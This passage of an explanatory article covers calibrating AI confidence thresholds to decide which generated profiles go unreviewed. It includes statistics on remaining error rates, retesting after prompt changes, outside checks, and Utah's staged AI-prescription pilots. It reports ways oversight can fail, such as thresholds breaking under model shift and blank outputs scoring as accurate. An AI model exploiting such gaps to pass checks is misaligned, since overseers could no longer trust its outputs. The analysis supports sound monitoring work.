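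- It averages over all the calibration samples the team might have drawn. When Mohri and Hashimoto set thresholds on 25 texts and tested them on 25 others, the results varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because the test sets were so small. Standard theory puts the variation due to the calibration sample alone at about 8 points for 25 texts and 2 points for 500.

The most important assumption is that new texts come from the same source as the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately violated this assumption. When they set thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to text from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test texts with plausible false ones.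 Adding false claims to the calibration data in the same proportion restored accuracy but left many more texts empty.

An empty text counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so a team that tracks only accuracy could mistake a product that returns blank pages for a very reliable one. Chen and colleagues suggest also tracking how many texts keep at least one claim, and how many still contain enough to answer the user's question.

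Deleting claims can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. The method in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) aims to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual.

Bouchard and colleagues tested a simpler approach with no guarantee. When they deleted the lowest-confidence half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 false ones and 27 of the 72 true ones. They warn that the shortened text looks more certain than the original, so readers may trust the remaining errors more. Their software therefore also shows the original text and the score of every claim, including deleted ones. The company could do the same for its analysts.

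### Estimating the errors that remain

After choosing a threshold, the team has to check a random sample of the profiles that no person will read, to estimate how many errors are left in them. Reviewers who read only the flagged profiles never see the errors that were not flagged, so their records can look excellent while those errors reach the analysts.

Let $p$ be the share of accepted profiles that contain an error. The chance of finding no errors in $n$ independently sampled profiles is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

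$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 profiles without an error, the limit is about 1%. If the true error rate were higher, a clean sample of this size would occur less than 5% of the time. One error among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. A limit of 0.1% would take a clean sample of about 3,000, so small samples can't justify leaving outputs unchecked when an error is very expensive.

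The rule is easy to misuse. Errors cluster within a text, so 300 claims from 12 profiles don't count as 300 independent outputs. The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find only 80%, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. A team that keeps drawing new samples until one is clean will eventually get one by luck. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of at least one clean sample in five attempts is 22%.

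### Testing again after a change

The threshold should be tested again whenever the model, the prompt or the group of users changes, because any of these changes can make it wrong. Changes to the prompt are easy to overlook. When Bakman and colleagues added instructions to be confident and avoid hesitation, many measures became worse at ranking answers. Token-based measures worsened most in GPT-4o-mini, while measures based on agreement were less affected. A company that rewrites its prompt to make the profiles sound more authoritative could therefore damage its error detection without changing the model. Typing errors and earlier questions in the same chat had little effect on most measures.

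A sudden change in the share of profiles the threshold flags is a warning sign. But that share can stay the same while more errors end up in accepted profiles, so the team should keep checking a small random sample of those profiles for as long as the product runs.

### Checks that don't depend on the model's confidence

Self-assessment is available for almost any output, but often a team can also use evidence from outside the model.

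| Check | When a team can use it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The output is code or a calculation | Faults in situations that the tests don't cover |
| Looking up names and citations | A database lists the real ones | Real sources that the text describes wrongly |
| Comparing claims with a source document | The team has a document that covers the claims | Errors in the document itself |
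| Human review | Someone qualified has the time | Errors that a hurried reader overlooks |
| Self-assessment | The team has labelled examples of the same kind | Errors that the model makes every time |

When a source document exists, checking claims against it is a strong alternative to asking a model how confident it is. Chen and colleagues used small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. On biographies, the version that compared each claim with the whole Wikipedia page did as well as or better than confidence scores from much larger language models, even though those models could also see the page. For the same amount of text, it needed about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and less than a hundredth if the larger model scores each claim five times and averages the results. But Chen and colleagues assumed that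 the right document was always available. In a real product, a search may return the wrong page, which may make a true claim look unsupported.

The company could check most claims about a firm's revenue or directors against its public filings. It can't check sentences about the firm's prospects this way, so it would need self-assessment or a human reader for those. Outside checks should run first, because they remove some errors and change the mix of errors that remains. The team should then set its confidence threshold using the profiles that pass. If it uses agents, it can add a prompt to find bugs or restart finished runs with low final confidence, and test the result in the same way.

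### Utah's staged release of AI prescriptions

A pilot in the US state of Utah shows how a company can introduce an AI system gradually, with people checking less as evidence builds up. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults in the state AI prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that clinicians handle any other medication and that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

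ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to about 500 further patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

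To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. None of these conditions depends on how confident the AI is in its own prescriptions.

The first stage can't establish much about the AI's safety. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such events is about 3%, and that figure describes the AI together with two physicians who could stop a bad prescription. Finding none in the next 500 patients would be better evidence, with a limit of about 0.6%. Even then, a poor choice of acne cream may just fail to work, which wouldn't count as a serious adverse event. Agreement with physicians is more informative, but if they agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be as low as 90%. Physicians who review a finished prescription may also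 accept choices they wouldn't have made themselves.

Legion's pilot for renewing some psychiatric prescriptions sets a stricter standard. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the company must reach more than 98% agreement over 250 cases that clinicians review in advance, then 99% over another 1,000 reviewed afterwards. Passing the first test would support a true agreement rate of at least about 96%, and passing the second would support at least about 98%. The larger samples make sense because a mistake with psychiatric medication can do more harm than one with acne cream.

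Who does the labelling also matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the early results of another renewal pilot came from the company's own physicians, and that the state has started an independent review. KSL reports that in the acne pilot, Nolla sends the state monthly figures on its patients and their outcomes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some rules for 12 months but doesn't endorse the product. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law the agreement doesn't waive.
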